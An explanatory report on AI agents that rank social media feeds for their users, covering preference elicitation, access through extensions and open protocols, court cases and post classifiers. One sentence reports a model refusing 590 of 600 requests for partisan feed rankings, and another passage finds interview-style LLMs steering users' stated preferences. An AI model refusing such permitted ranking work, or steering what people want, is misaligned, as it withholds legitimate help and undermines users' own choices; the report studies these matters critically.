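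Although a written instruction changed the outcome so much, asking each user for one often gives disappointing results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to an "articulation gap", meaning that people want control over their feeds but do not foresee the choices their instructions leave open. One participant asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours, but disliked the resulting feed because most of it was about soccer and they had meant American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was.

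The researchers connect this to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe we understand something until we have to explain it step by step. People also plan for the posts they hope to see and forget the ones they would want to keep out.

The person in the earlier bicycle example might tell an agent, "More bicycle repair, fewer arguments about cyclists." This leaves unclear whether a heated thread about a new local bike lane counts as an argument or as local news, and whether the person wants to read about a cyclist's death.

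### Weights on named values

One way to get fuller instructions is to ask people how much they want to see of each value on a fixed list. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, tradition, pleasure and caring. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and values on opposite sides, such as achievement and caring, tend to conflict.

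GPT-4o, an LLM, scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3. The platform computes the same kind of weighted sum, but from predicted clicks and replies instead of values. GPT-4o's scores were usually about as close to the average human rating as a single human rater's were.

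In the first experiment, 141 users of X in the United States filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then saw two unlabelled feeds built from posts that X had selected for them. One kept X's order and the other ranked the posts by a value that the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the feed that contained more of that value 76.1 per cent of the time. The rate was about 90 per cent when the value was caring, but 47 per cent, no better than guessing, when it was avoiding upsetting others.

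In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed more than one. The weights therefore have a visible effect, but the researchers did not test whether people preferred the new feed or benefited from it. The slider settings also matched the questionnaire answers only loosely, with a correlation of 0.39, perhaps because someone can value humility in life and still want to hear about their colleagues' successes.

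*Alexandria* (2025) offers a larger library of 78 values for re-ranking feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that it draws on six systems of values but does not represent which of them conflict. A longer list lets people describe what they want in more ways, but it also takes longer to read before they can start.

An agent can't learn from a list of general values that someone is interested in bicycle brakes. Users also can't use sliders to set a condition, such as wanting to see caring only in political posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting users describe such preferences in plain language.

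### Descriptions in plain language

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, built a tool that turns a written description into a working feed on Bluesky, a social network that allows outside software to supply feeds. An LLM converts the description into a list of sources and a list of preferences, and the user can edit both. The software collects recent posts from those sources. An LLM then gives each post a relevance score:

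| Instruction that the post matches | Score |
|---|---|
| Strongly prefer | 8–10 |
| Prefer | 5–7 |
| None | 3–4 |
| Show less often | 1–2 |
| Never show | 0, and the software removes the post |

Finally, the software ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and the user chooses how much each one counts. It combines the three rankings with a weighted Borda count, which gives a post points for its place in each ranking.

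Suppose the cyclist writes: "Strongly prefer repair guides. Prefer local cycling news, even when it is upsetting. Show fewer arguments about cyclists." The cyclist wants relevance to count for 70 per cent, recency for 20 and popularity for 10. Five posts are available, so the top post in each ranking gets 4 points and the bottom one gets 0. The formula is

score = 0.7 × relevance points + 0.2 × recency points + 0.1 × popularity points

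With invented figures, the result is:

| Post | Relevance score | Relevance points | Recency points | Popularity points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's brake guide | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Report of a local cyclist's death | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Heated thread about a new bike lane | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Sneering post about cyclists | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |

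The agent shows the posts in this order. The upsetting news stays near the top because the user asked for it, and the sneering post goes to the bottom.

The order depends on whether the LLM treats the bike lane thread as an argument or as local news, and the written instruction supports either reading. Here the LLM treated it as an argument and gave it a 2. If it had treated it as local news and given it a 7, the thread would have received 3 relevance points and a final score of 3.2, which would have put it first.

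The proportions matter just as much. If the user chooses 30 per cent relevance, 30 per cent recency and 40 per cent popularity, the thread comes first with 2.7, the sneering post second with 2.5, and the brake guide last with 1.2. Bonsai calculates popularity from likes, reposts and replies, so a user who weights popularity heavily brings back the engagement ranking that the feed was meant to replace.

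Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Separately, annotators compared posts with the instructions used to select them, and judged that 70 per cent were relevant and 7 per cent should have been excluded. Such a small group of willing users cannot show how many ordinary people would make the effort to build a feed. Few people made the effort to use Facebook's detailed controls.

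### Interviews

Popowski and colleagues tried to close the articulation gap by having an LLM interview the user. It asks one question at a time, first about what the feed is for, then about which topics belong in it, and then about qualities such as tone. For example, it asked a fan of two sports teams whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some excitement. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

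The software turns the conversation into a specification that describes several grades of posts, from the best, which score 0.8 to 1, down to those to avoid, which score 0. One LLM prompt removes irrelevant posts and another grades the rest. The researchers separated these steps because, with a single prompt, posts on unwanted topics could score well for their other qualities.

The method was tested with 400 people. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description after reading a list of things to consider. The software built a feed from each description, using posts from Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds without being told which was which.

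| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent in the feeds based on their own first descriptions. The written guidance made no reliable difference, so the questions themselves seem to have helped. People who did the interview also rated both of their feeds more harshly than the other group did, perhaps because the interview had made them think about what they wanted.

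The interview improved the feed modestly, but more than a quarter of people preferred the feed based on their own short description. Some found the interview feed repetitive. One *Star Wars* fan got less *Star Wars* content after the interview, apparently because the extra preferences diluted the main one. The study lasted a single session, so it does not show whether people stay satisfied.

An interview also influences the user's answers. Participants often adopted the LLM's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly form their preferences during the conversation. This is awkward for an agent that is supposed to protect people from influence, because the LLM's examples can steer someone who started with only a vague idea, and the user is unlikely to notice. The researchers recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people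 revise their answers. Letting people answer an open question before they see any examples would also help.

### A model that imitates its user

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes training an LLM on one person's emails, chats and other writing until it can predict what that person would say and choose. This "guardian angel" would then act on the person's values without needing a specification of them, for example by screening messages for scams and propaganda.

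The model would train continually, learning each time the user corrected a mistake, whereas an ordinary chatbot may repeat the mistake in the next session. Several versions of the model could run side by side, and the agent would ask the user where their answers differed. It would ask many questions at first and later only a few hard ones each day. Branwen expects well-chosen questions to reveal far more than the same amount of passively collected text, because people's values and personalities differ in relatively few ways.

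This proposal has no results. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype, to be trained on about a gigabyte of the writer's own text. Branwen suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month, which would limit early versions to wealthy users and professionals.

Emails and chats are behaviour too, so a model that learns from what someone wrote at 2 a.m. may imitate their impulses as faithfully as their considered preferences. Corrections and questions could separate the two, but only if the agent asks when the user is thinking carefully. Branwen argues that nobody has to solve the problem of changing values in general, since the agent can simply ask its user. Asking can correct errors in the model, but it doesn't help when a feed has already changed what the user wants.

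### Judgements that better questions cannot settle

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which will sometimes be wrong. Suppose someone tells the agent to stop showing videos at midnight, and at midnight asks for one more. The rule may reflect careful thought or guilt, and the later request may have a good reason, such as a cancelled morning meeting. The agent could let the user decide in advance how hard the rule should be to break, perhaps by requiring a ten-minute wait. El Malki and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from a related tool, the scheduling tool MyTime, which cut people's use of apps they considered a poor use of time by 21 per cent and left their use of other apps unchanged.

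People may also ask for comfort at the expense of accuracy. Popowski and colleagues warn that custom feeds could let people avoid all news or surround themselves with misinformation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can reduce any value relative to the rest of the population, or adding widely appreciated posts that express opposing values. Either measure would override the user to some degree, and a less hostile feed may also be less enjoyable, which later experiments test. A milder rule would let people leave out upsetting subjects but require the agent to say what it has left out and answer truthfully if asked.

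The case for refusing a request is strongest when it would harm someone else. For example, a person could build a feed that finds posts by members of a vulnerable group so that others can harass them. The feed could expose people with tiny audiences who never expected the attention. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the only good reason to coerce an adult is to prevent harm to others, not to protect the adult's own good. Under Mill's rule, an agent may refuse to help with harassment but not with a feed full of celebrity gossip. In practice, the company that supplies the LLM has often already decided what the agent will refuse. When Ghasemian and colleagues explicitly asked for partisan rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests.

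Users' wishes also change, and the agent should not hold people to what they wanted last year. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recommend letting people revisit their settings whenever they choose. A builder could also keep dated copies of a user's instructions and occasionally show an old set beside the current one. Someone whose interest has shifted from repair to arguments could then say whether they welcome the change. They might approve of it only because the feed has influenced them, but they would at least be comparing it with instructions they wrote themselves.

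It is still unclear who should instruct a child's agent. Mill excluded children from the rule, and parents already make many such choices for them. But a parent's wishes can conflict with a child's interests, as when a teenager looks for information about sexuality or about abuse at home. A sensible arrangement would let parents set limits for young children, give teenagers more control as they grow older, and never hide from a child that the agent reports to a parent. The research offers little guidance on this question because Bonsai, the experiments with values and the YouTube study all used adult participants.

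### User sovereignty and built-in limits

Branwen argues most forcefully for letting the user decide. A guardian angel may guide its user only in ways that come from the user, and it must be able to express views that its developer finds offensive. Otherwise it is another system through which a company influences people, more intimate than a feed, and users would have good reason not to trust it.

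There is also practical evidence that central rules fit some people badly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which platforms mistook minority users' accounts of the racist abuse they had received for hate speech. Other people want to see misinformation to discuss it with relatives who believe it. A built-in filter for extremist content would make similar mistakes. Even the two people who labelled such videos in the YouTube study agreed only moderately with each other.

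Supporters of built-in limits can point out that telling an agent to match a person's history is also a designer's choice. On two of the three models, that instruction gave people with a taste for extremist videos more of them. Few users would think to ask for a safeguard against this. The added instructions in that study sharply reduced such videos and still matched people's interests at least as well as YouTube did.

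Given these arguments, a builder can justify fixed limits on requests that would harm other people. For choices that mainly affect the user, it is better to have a protective default that the user can read and switch off, such as an instruction to demote conspiratorial videos. Most people will probably leave it on, so whoever writes the default will still have considerable influence. But users will know whether they have switched it off, whereas users who rely on an LLM's unstated tendencies won't know what protection they have, if any.

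## Getting access to the feed, and who runs the agent

Even with good instructions, an agent can't help unless it can read the feed and change what the person sees. It can work from several places, which differ in how much of the feed it can see and change, and in who can block it.

| Where the agent works | What it can see | What it can change | Who can shut it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts the platform has already sent to the page | Anything on the page, and any setting the user could change | The platform, by redesigning the page, blocking the tool or suing |
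| Phone app or operating system | What is on the screen, if the phone allows it | Very little, apart from tapping and scrolling for the user | The maker of the phone's software, and the platform |
| Custom feed on an open protocol | Every public post on the network | The whole selection and its order | The network's operators, if they change the rules |
| Middleware on a closed platform | Whatever the platform agrees to share | Whatever the platform agrees to | The platform |
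| The platform's own controls | The full candidate set and the user's whole history | Whatever the company decides to offer | The company |

### In the browser and on the phone

A browser extension is a small program that can read and rewrite a web page after the site's servers send it to the user's computer. It could take the sneering post out of the cyclist's feed and move the brake guide to the top without the platform's agreement. Safi's *MyFeed* presents an extension that captures a person's timelines on X, Reddit and Instagram, sorts the posts into views by author or topic, and sends an alert when chosen people post. Safi calls it "local-first", which normally means the data stays mainly on the user's own machine.

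An extension, like any agent that only re-ranks, is limited to what the platform has sent. If 18 of the 20 posts on a page are quarrels, hiding them leaves two. The extension can affect what the platform sends next by pressing buttons for the user, such as "not interested" or "unfollow". But any redesign of the page can break the extension, so someone has to keep repairing it.

On a phone, most people use the platform's app, and browser extensions do not work inside apps. Phone operating systems isolate apps from each other for security, so an agent cannot rewrite what another app displays. Android makes a partial exception for accessibility services, which help disabled people by reading the screen and pressing buttons for them. An agent could use the same mechanism to scroll past a post, but it would see only what the person sees, and Google could remove it from its app store. Apple does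 not give outside developers such broad access. The practical alternative is to open the platform's website in a phone browser that accepts extensions, which many people will find less convenient than the app.

### Feeds on an open protocol

Bluesky avoids most of these problems because it runs on the AT Protocol, a set of shared technical rules that lets outside software read the network's public posts. Anyone can write a program that picks from these posts, and Bluesky's app will display the result as a feed. Bonsai, the feed-building tool described in the previous section, works this way. Such a program makes its own selection, so it can find a brake guide that no recommender would have shown the cyclist.

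Running such a feed can be cheap. One developer serves about 72,000 people from a gaming PC in a living room (Willison, 2026, *Serving the For You feed*). Greenwood and Garg (2026, *Paper Skygest*) built a feed of scientific papers posted by people in each user's network, and more than 1,000 people use it every day. Wiggins (2026, *A Bluesky feed for one*) made a feed just for himself by training a simple model on the posts he had liked.

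Until recently, most people who wanted their own feed had to write code. Attie, an app that Bluesky unveiled in March 2026, builds one from a plain description such as "electronic music from people in my network". According to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026), Jay Graber stepped back from running Bluesky to develop Attie, which was invitation-only at launch. The Letter Two's *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media* (2026) reports that Attie also draws on what a person has liked and discussed on Bluesky and in other apps that use the same open protocol. The user can take the finished feed to other supported apps. MySky, by Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta (September 2026), also takes the open-protocol approach.

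Even with open access, someone still has to decide what the feed should optimize for. The living-room feed recommends what people with similar likes are liking, so it still infers what people want from their behaviour. Wiggins found that his own likes were often social gestures, so they were a poor guide to what he wanted to read. An open protocol also doesn't provide access to posts from friends who post only on Instagram.

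### Middleware on closed platforms

Middleware is third-party software, chosen by the user, that filters or ranks a platform's content. *Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) describes the aim as a marketplace for recommender algorithms that work on top of existing platforms. Facebook and TikTok users currently can't replace the platform's goal, such as increasing time spent, with a different one. With middleware, the cyclist could keep the same account and friends but choose another company or a charity to rank the posts.

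If a platform shared its candidate set, an outside agent would have far more to work with than an extension has. Few platforms have reason to share it. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) note in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* that wide adoption of middleware has long depended on the cooperation of the major platforms.

Devin Gaffney, who founded the Bluesky feed builder Graze, thinks platforms should have no say in the matter. In Mercury's *Devin Gaffney wants to overthrow the algorithm*, he compares them to a power company, which may repair the line to a house but cannot tell the household what lamp to use. The comparison works well for ranking, which mainly affects the person reading the feed, but less well for data, because a feed contains other people's posts.

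### Controls that platforms provide

In the past year the large platforms have begun to offer some of this control themselves. *Social media's next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that Threads launched "Your Algo" on 16 June 2026. Users tell it privately what they want to see more or less of. Each request lasts one, three or seven days, so users have to repeat it at least weekly to keep it in effect.

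Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics Instagram has inferred they care about and lets them change the list. In December 2025 it covered only reels, Instagram's short videos, and in June 2026 it expanded to the main feed and the explore page. TikTok has had sliders for broad topics since 2024. In 2025 it added filters that catch related words, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation".

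Chollet thought platforms would probably never let users set the objective. These tools do not quite prove him wrong, because they let people adjust the topics while the company still chooses what the system maximises.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, show how the two can combine. Their system, built at Meta, turns a person's requests and button presses into a written profile of likes and dislikes. When the profile gains a new interest, the software searches Meta's whole stock of posts for suitable items and adds some of them to the ordinary candidates. An LLM then scores how well each candidate matches the profile, and the software discards any that fall below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

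final score = α × match with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the brake guide scores 0.9 for its match with the profile and 0.2 for predicted engagement, while a heated thread scores 0.2 and 0.9. If α is 0.7, the guide wins by 0.69 to 0.41. If α is 0.3, the thread wins by the same margin. Meta chooses α, and its engineers do not publish the value.

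Meta tested the system for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. The trial included only the buttons that offer specific reasons for disliking a post, not the full conversational assistant. People dismissed 1.7 per cent fewer posts and disliked 2.7 per cent fewer than a control group did. When Meta added the buttons without changing the ranking, neither figure fell reliably. The improvements are small, and fewer complaints about posts do not show that anyone was happier with the time they spent.

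The same work also reports predictions from Meta's existing models of how likely a person is to press "show less" on a post. Near the top of the range, the prediction was 0.208 for posts that matched what people had asked for and 0.199 for posts that went against it. The platform's behavioural models could therefore barely identify the posts that users had said they did not want.

A platform can build a more capable agent than any outsider can, because it has all the posts and can search them quickly. But it also decides how much the user's wishes count, and it can withdraw the feature. Xu, Qi and colleagues add that people who never use the controls mostly get the ordinary ranking.

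### Profiles that users carry between services

Someone who has trained Threads to show less stressful news still has to train TikTok. A profile that belonged to the user could work on both. Liu and Wang propose such a profile, a "user-controlled intent layer", in a paper on governable personalisation that sets out a research programme and not a tested system. They contrast it with platforms' current profiles, which consist mostly of numbers that help predict behaviour and that people can neither read nor edit. An LLM assistant may keep a written memory that users can correct, but the intent layer would also hold temporary goals, exceptions and limits on what the assistant may do. The cyclist's layer might contain a lasting interest in repair, a request for no arguments this week, and a ban on passing any of this to shopping sites.

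Choosing a format for the profile is difficult. People can read and edit plain language, but software does not interpret it consistently. Lists of numbers, like those X uses to match people with posts, make it easy to find suitable items, but nobody can interpret them or correct a mistake. Liu and Wang suggest keeping both, together with a structured record of where each preference came from, how long it lasts and where it applies.

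A portable profile would make it easier to leave a platform, because a new service would not have to learn about the person from scratch. Losing control of it would also be dangerous, because a profile that covers someone's reading, shopping and travel can reveal things that no single company could have worked out. Liu and Wang conclude that portability has little value unless people can limit what each service receives and uses, check what it did, and withdraw permission. Withdrawing permission stops future access, but a service may keep what it has already copied.

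### Zuckerman v. Meta

If a platform won't cooperate, a developer may still be able to build an agent that works through the user's own account, but the legal risk has already stopped at least one tool.

Louis Barclay, a developer in the United Kingdom, made a browser extension called Unfollow Everything. In 2021 Facebook (now Meta) sent him a cease-and-desist letter, and he took the extension down rather than risk a lawsuit. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a similar tool called Unfollow Everything 2.0. It would automatically unfollow all of a user's friends, groups and pages, effectively turning off the news feed. Users could also choose to give data to a study of how this control over their feed affected their behaviour and wellbeing.

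Zuckerman expected Meta to threaten him too, so he went to court before releasing his unfollowing tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed the case for him on 1 May 2024. According to the institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the case relied on Section 230, the US law best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. A separate part of that law protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. Zuckerman's lawyers argued that the tool does this, so Meta could not sue him for releasing it. They asked the court, if it disagreed, to declare that the tool broke neither Meta's terms of service nor the federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion.

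Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed from the bench. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, she thought Zuckerman needed to code the tool before the court could resolve the dispute. The court dismissed the case on 22 November 2024 "without prejudice", which means he could bring it again. The institute now lists the case as concluded.

So no court decided the Section 230 argument. The ruling also means developers have to pay to build a tool before they can learn whether they may release it. A victory would have covered agents that hide posts better than agents that fetch new posts or reorder them, because hiding a post more clearly restricts access to it.

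### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important decision so far concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's own browser then sends requests to Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its agents were not welcome. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had tried to hide the assistant by presenting Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

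Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agents off Amazon and destroy the data they had collected. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on Facebook's earlier case against Power Ventures. The courts held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed.

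The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that only a person or a company can do that, and that the assistant is a tool. He concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, since the user's browser did all the communicating. He added that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's side, called the result "a win for user control" in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

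The same court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that also shops for people. The next day it filed a new version of its complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law in both disputes, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Customers who send Muse to the store see a notice saying that an unauthorised agent breaks the conditions they agreed to.

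The August ruling means that a feed agent's technical design affects its legal risk. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that it is safer for the user's device to contact the platform. An extension that reorders posts already on the user's computer looks safer still. In an earlier case against the company BrandTotal, a court declined to apply the CFAA to an extension that only recorded what Facebook had sent to its users. Sato's agent, which opens extra pages out of the user's sight, is closer to Comet. The August ruling might not help at all if the agent's maker logged in to the platform from its own servers. The court also left open what would follow if a company had more control over its agent.

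In a footnote to the ruling, Smith also states that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control access. A small developer could therefore comply with the hacking laws and still be put out of business by a contract claim. hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn, won in the Ninth Circuit under the CFAA, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

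### European rules

EU law places duties on the platforms themselves. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Users can therefore leave the personalised feed, but the alternative is usually a chronological or popularity-based list, and the experiment on X described earlier suggests that a chronological feed can preserve the effects of earlier recommendations.

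The same act requires these platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to people's mental wellbeing, and its preamble mentions interface designs that may encourage addictive behaviour. This duty doesn't directly help an outside agent, but the agent would have less to do if a platform removed autoplay.

The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, as adopted requires the largest messaging services to be able to work with other services, but does not require this of social media feeds. It also gives people continuous access to the data they generate on the largest platforms, which an agent could use to learn about its user. Neither law, as adopted, requires a platform to let an outside agent rank its feed.

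### The platforms' reasons for refusing

Amazon's objections to Muse cover most of those a platform might raise against any agent. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. It also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta had said at Muse's launch that secure storage lets the agent use people's passwords without seeing them.

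The security concern is reasonable. Software that can act in someone's account can spend their money or post in their name, and a company that holds login details for millions of people is an obvious target for thieves. But in the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit found the evidence limited. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity says that passwords stay on the user's device (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025).

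The privacy argument is stronger for social media, because a feed is full of things other people wrote. A friend who shares bad news with 50 followers has not agreed to let one follower's agent send it to an AI company. Most of the Facebook users whose information reached Cambridge Analytica had never installed the app that collected it, but had a friend who did. Platforms therefore have a legitimate reason to be careful about agents that copy posts elsewhere, but much less reason to object to agents that hide posts on the user's own screen.

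Platforms also have commercial reasons to block agents. Perplexity says that Amazon wants to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Amazon has its own shopping agents, including Rufus. It also complained to Business Insider that agents bypass its personalisation and show people products that don't reflect their history. A user-side agent is meant to bypass the platform's personalisation.

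Much of the dispute is about whether agents must identify themselves. Amazon wants them to do so in a line of text that browsers send with each request. This would help Amazon trace abuse, but it would also let Amazon block any agent it dislikes, which is why Perplexity's refusal to send the line was central to the case. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would help users only if it also limited the platform's right to block those agents.

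### Whose agent is it?

Web browsers are technically called "user agents". Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, argues for loyal user agents, meaning software that serves its user even when a company would prefer otherwise. Access to the feed is not enough to make an agent loyal, because an agent that bypasses the platform's control may put the user under another company's control.

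Meta's Muse is the obvious example of the conflict of interest that arises when one company runs both the agent and the feed. Meta makes its money from advertising on feeds designed to hold attention. Its lawyers moved to dismiss Zuckerman's case, which sought protection for a tool that gives people control over Facebook, and Meta now promotes the idea of an agent that acts for people on Amazon. Its agent may serve users well on another company's site, but there is little reason to expect the same on Instagram.

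An independent maker can develop a similar conflict. If advertising pays for the agent, the maker gains when people use it more and when it recommends what sponsors sell. Liu and Wang point out that an assistant often suggests only one or two options, so a paid place among them is worth more than a place in a long list, and the user may mistake it for advice. They want sponsorship to be visible and the user's instructions to override it. A subscription removes most of this incentive but excludes people who can't pay, as Branwen's guardian angel would at first.

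Whoever runs the model may also see what the user reads. Comet's screenshots go to Perplexity's servers, and a feed agent built the same way would send its maker screenshots of the user's feed. A model running on the user's own computer avoids this, though it will usually be weaker. Even an independent app can depend heavily on a supplier. Attie runs on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, so a change in Anthropic's prices or rules could affect what Attie does for its users.

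Small projects have the fewest conflicts of interest but the least certain future. The person serving 72,000 people from a living room has no advertisers to please, but the feed stops if that person loses interest. Graze has been sold since Gaffney founded it, and a new owner may have different plans for the feeds people built there. A builder who wants users to trust the agent should therefore store users' instructions in a form they can read and take elsewhere. Publishing the code and doing as much of the work as possible on the user's device also helps. The builder should seek funding from users or a foundation before turning to advertisers.

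## Data and models for judging posts

Once an agent can read a feed, it has to judge each post before the user scrolls past it. For the cyclist in the earlier example, it would have to recognise that a post is about bicycles, tell a sneer from a friendly joke, notice that a repair tip is dangerous, and predict whether the cyclist will be glad to have read the post. Each of these judgements needs different data.

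| What the agent estimates | What it needs to know | Where that can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The post's text and pictures | An LLM's general training |
| Tone | The same, plus the surrounding thread and what this user finds hostile | An LLM's general training and the user's corrections |
| Accuracy | The post's claims, and reliable recent sources to compare them with | A search for each doubtful claim |
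| Effect on this user | What the user saw, and how they felt or behaved afterwards | The user |

Someone who doesn't know the reader could check a post's topic, tone and accuracy, but its effect depends on who reads it. A report of a cyclist's death might lead one person to buy better lights and keep another awake at night.

### One person's data and a platform's logs

If the cyclist sees 300 posts a day and reacts to 1 per cent of them, a higher rate than on most platforms, an agent gets three reactions a day to learn from, or about 90 a month. A platform with 100 million such users collects 300 million a day. By the time a post reaches the cyclist, the platform may already have reactions to it from thousands of similar people, while the agent has only the post and the cyclist's short history of reactions.

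Careful processing gets more information out of a short click history. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) presents DiscomfortFilter, a browser extension that builds a profile from one person's clicks. Each time the person clicks on an item, an LLM compares it with an item they ignored on the same screen and lists features that might explain the choice. The software then ranks these features by how often they win these comparisons and what they win against. The researchers tested the profiles on public records of news clicks by having eight LLMs predict which of four articles a person would open. All eight did best with these profiles, and some small open models matched a commercial one. But the test measured how well the models predicted clicks, which are a poor guide to what people want.

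The user can also tell the agent things that no platform log contains, such as why they didn't want to see a post or how they felt the next morning about an evening of scrolling.

### Where the training signal comes from

The most direct source of data is the user's own corrections. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared three ways of teaching a filter what someone dislikes: labelling comments to train a simple classifier, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to GPT-4. Thirty-seven people with little knowledge of programming imagined running a YouTube channel and spent 15 minutes on each method, using real comments on videos about gun control.

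The descriptions worked best. Their recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches, was about 21 percentage points higher than that of labels and 23 points higher than that of rules. People also read an average of only 53 comments while writing descriptions, against 133 while labelling, which matters when the comments are abusive. But precision, the share of removals that are correct, hardly improved after the first few minutes with any method. Participants found it easier to describe another kind of unwanted comment than to make an existing description more exact. One participant pasted in a comment as an example of what to remove, but the filter still let it through. *Guardian Angels* adds that each correction written into a prompt takes up space and may cause new errors.

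A model can learn more if many users pool their labels. At the end of July 2026 LinkedIn added a button for reporting that a post "seems like AI slop". Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that slop is hard to define and that the reports let LinkedIn tune its models (Fortune, 2026). The maker of an independent agent could pool its users' corrections in the same way, although organised groups could mislabel posts they oppose. Pooling helps only where people agree. For half of the gun control comments, at most 75 per cent of participants made the same choice about removal.

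Public classifiers are models that someone else has already trained on pooled labels. One of the most widely used is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scores text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as toxicity and threat. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026 and its operators will not help users migrate. Any agent that relies on Perspective API will therefore need a replacement.

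LLMs can do much of this work from a written description alone, which researchers call zero-shot classification. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on text posts from Bluesky, giving them short definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. The three open models, each small enough to run on one 24-gigabyte graphics card, caught 81 to 97 per cent of the offending posts and correctly passed 91 to 100 per cent of the others. The four commercial models did about as well. These rates come from posts on which the human judges agreed, so the models would probably make more errors on posts that divide human judges.

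A model's general knowledge isn't enough to judge every post. In the gun control experiment, GPT-4 missed what one participant considered obvious disinformation about Portland, Oregon. It also couldn't identify irrelevant comments, because it had no access to the videos. Newer models know more, but an agent still has to look up recent events and read the thread around a post.

Pooled labels, public classifiers and zero-shot judgements all measure a post's content. So do most user corrections, which record whether a post fit the user's instructions. To measure the effect on the user, the agent has to ask later, perhaps with a message each morning about whether the previous evening's scrolling was time well spent. These answers are scarce, and each one covers hundreds of posts.

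Good measurements of content cannot replace these reports. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The first cut views of offensive content by 12 per cent, and the second used an automatic classifier to hide far more of it. Users did not behave differently. They may still have felt better, but a classifier that scores posts cannot detect that.

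### Bouncer

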